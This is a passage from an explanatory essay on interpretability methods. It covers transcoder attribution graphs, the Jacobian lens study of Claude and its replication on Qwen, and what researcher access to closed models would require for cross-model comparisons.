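The opposite error is also possible, since two graphs may agree only because they come from similar transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues give addition as an example. Earlier work suggests that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the clock algorithm in small networks. Attribution graphs instead show "lookup table" latents, each for a particular combination of inputs. Transcoders are trained to reconstruct accurately but not to preserve geometry, so they can break a helix into separate pieces. If graphs for Claude and Llama both contained lookup tables, the cause might be the transcoders rather than how either model adds.

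One way to check for this is to repeat the analysis without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies using the model's own neurons and gets analogous results, so at least that finding doesn't seem to depend on the transcoders.

The choice of transcoder also affects how complete a graph is. A common measure is the replacement score, the share of influence in the graph that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 and scored them on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs with a similar number of parameters, though not dramatically. The same ranking held in Llama 3.2 1B.

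Measures of transcoder quality can disagree. Fine-tuning one set of GPT-2 transcoders to match the original model's predictions improved the KL divergence from those predictions (from 0.33 to 0.20) but worsened the replacement score (from 0.723 to 0.705). Two teams using different measures could therefore choose different transcoders and end up with different graphs.

A single graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. In many graphs, error nodes carry so much of the influence that researchers can't trace the important paths.

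### The Jacobian lens

A more recent finding from Anthropic has been checked more quickly and in more detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. It argues that the model has a small set of representations that it can put into words and also uses for reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing.

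The method behind the study, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector change another. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. They averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts, so that the result would reflect the model's general tendencies more than any one context. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then convert the result into word scores in the same way as the model does at its last layer.

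A two-dimensional example shows why the matrix matters. Suppose the last layer decodes the first coordinate as "dog" and the second as "cat", but the layers before it swap the two coordinates. The logit lens, an older method, would decode an activation of (1, 0) from before the swap as "dog", because it uses the last layer's coordinates for every layer. The average Jacobian includes the swap and turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the J-lens correctly decodes the activation as "cat".

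Each word in the vocabulary has a J-lens direction, and Anthropic calls the sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. The swap changed Claude's reports and inferences, so it identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. It did not affect automatic prediction, and Claude kept writing in Spanish.

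### The lens runs on many models

Anthropic released a software library for the J-lens, and the Hugging Face page *jacobian lens* offers lenses already fitted to open models. Soon after the launch, Neuronpedia (2026) supported 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Its developers warn that it's easy to steer smaller models too strongly when swapping concepts. The method therefore runs on models from four developers, but this doesn't show that those models have a workspace like Claude's.

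The best evidence on this question is a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Nanda reports it in the same set of commentaries. The three researchers averaged over 25 prompts instead of 1,000, used the second-to-last layer as the endpoint, and skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because those tokens had very large activations.

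| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept to change what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Layers fall into distinct bands | Similar bands, less clean |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
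| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate, but the table supports a more limited conclusion. The poetry and arithmetic experiments, which were among those he found most convincing on Claude, both failed on Qwen. He suggests that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures, but the replication does not establish whether the cause is one of these or a real difference between the models.

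The two-step questions show how an effect can recur in an open model without confirming the original finding. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate step is France and the answer is Paris. If swapping France for another country inside the model changes the answer, the model seems to be using France as a step. But suppose the direction for France is (1, 0) and the direction for Paris is (0.8, 0.6). Removing 5 units of France then also removes 4 units of Paris, so the swap could change the answer even if the model never used France. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked much better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs such as France and Paris.

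Comparing several models is also difficult because they must all be able to do the task. *small models have a global workspace* tested five small models and found no two-step question that all five answered correctly. Differences in their lens results could therefore reflect which questions each model could answer. The post also warns that automatic scoring that checks only the first token can mark a correct answer wrong, because Qwen may produce "S" as the first token of "Strawberry".

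### The vocabulary limits what the lens can find

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary one direction, so in its basic form it misses concepts that take several tokens to write. Its results therefore depend on the tokenizer. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group noticed that four of them, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", often appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous text.

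Steering against these tokens also made Qwen worse at recognising context. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. In an example the researchers picked as an illustration, the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The results are preliminary. The researchers used two hand-picked prompts for each kind of task, and Nanda says they haven't ruled out every other explanation.

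Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations but no single token to reveal them. If so, the same lens code would find the concept in Qwen and miss it in Claude. The two word lists would then differ because the models have different vocabularies, even if their representations were similar.

### What an interface to closed models would have to fix

Replicating a finding on open models can't settle what happens inside Claude, so outsiders would need to run the same experiment on both. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access researchers need, drawing on 66 AI safety papers and 12 interviews. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models from the researchers' own organisation, 9 used open models, 2 combined several kinds of access, and none relied on a commercial interface alone.

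Bucknall and Trager recommend special interfaces for researchers, with core features such as output scores, fine-tuning, stable versions, model families and more information about each model. Reading and changing activations isn't on this core list, although they conclude that interpretability research often needs both. An interface for comparing internal findings would have to specify more:

| Requirement | What the interface would specify |
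|---|---|
| Named sites | The exact point in the computation, such as "residual stream leaving block 12", and the total number of blocks |
| Precision | The number format of the weights and activations, and the attention implementation |
| Tokenisation | The tokens the model received, including special tokens and padding |
| Reference prompts | Expected activations and output scores, with the normal size of rounding differences |
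| Model version | A fixed identifier, and whether the model is a base or chat model |
| Dictionaries | Permission to train or load an SAE or transcoder, with more than one seed |

Reference prompts matter because a wrong setup often produces believable results. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four failed attempts to get the lens's conventions right, including whether "layer ℓ" means the residual stream entering a block or leaving it. Every version gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors. With a closed model, the developer would have to supply the reference values. It could publish an activation's projections onto a few fixed random directions, which would catch most mistakes without revealing the whole activation. These values would confirm that a researcher is reading Claude correctly, but they wouldn't put Claude's activations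 on the same scale as Llama's.

Researchers may need information about a model's version to interpret a result correctly. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback and later learned that the model probably hadn't been trained that way. In another study, researchers couldn't measure the effect of instruction tuning by comparing two groups of OpenAI models, because they didn't know whether the base models were the same.

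The NDIF project has proposed using one programming interface for open and closed models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes this as a long-term goal, with research on large open models such as Llama 3 405B as the first step. Since an NNsight experiment is a graph that researchers can save and send to another machine, they could in principle send the same experiment to Claude and Llama if both models used the same names for their sites. Bau also lists automatic model updates as a benefit, but an update between two runs could change the result, so comparisons would require the old version to stay available.

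Researchers can run some experiments without seeing the activations. In the patching experiment with England and France, the researcher only has to see how the scores for "London" and "Paris" change, so the developer's server could do the patching and return two numbers. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that this kind of causal test could work without revealing activations, while another warned that it would still reveal a lot about the architecture.

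The J-lens would need more access, but not a trained dictionary. According to Nanda, Anthropic's tests show that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000. Each prompt takes one backward pass (a run that computes gradients) per entry in the residual stream, so 10 prompts on a model with 4,096 entries take about 41,000 backward passes. An SAE comparison would be much more demanding, since outsiders would have to train dictionaries on the closed model's activations. If they had to use the developer's dictionary, they couldn't match its training text to that of the Llama dictionary or measure how much its latents depend on the random seed.

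### Checks that are possible now

The field still has "no shared operational definition of access", according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a meeting of about 40 experts at the security think tank.

Outsiders can ask a closed model's developer to run tests for them. Anthropic showed its J-lens paper to the commentators before publication and added analyses partly in response to their questions. For example, Dehaene and Naccache asked whether concepts enter the J-space all at once or gradually. In a later analysis using ambiguous evidence, the early layers represented the ambiguity and the J-space then settled quickly on one interpretation. Nanda asked whether related word directions could explain the results on two-step questions, and the researchers ran follow-up experiments that counted against this. Such requests can rule out alternative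 explanations, but outsiders still have to trust the developer's code and its choice of what to report.

A developer could also publish the full experiment on an open model alongside the closed one, with the same code, prompts and scoring. If Anthropic had done this for Qwen, Nanda's group could have compared their poetry and arithmetic results with Anthropic's. The replication would probably be at fault if Anthropic's code had succeeded on Qwen, while a real difference between Qwen and Claude would be more likely if that code had failed too.
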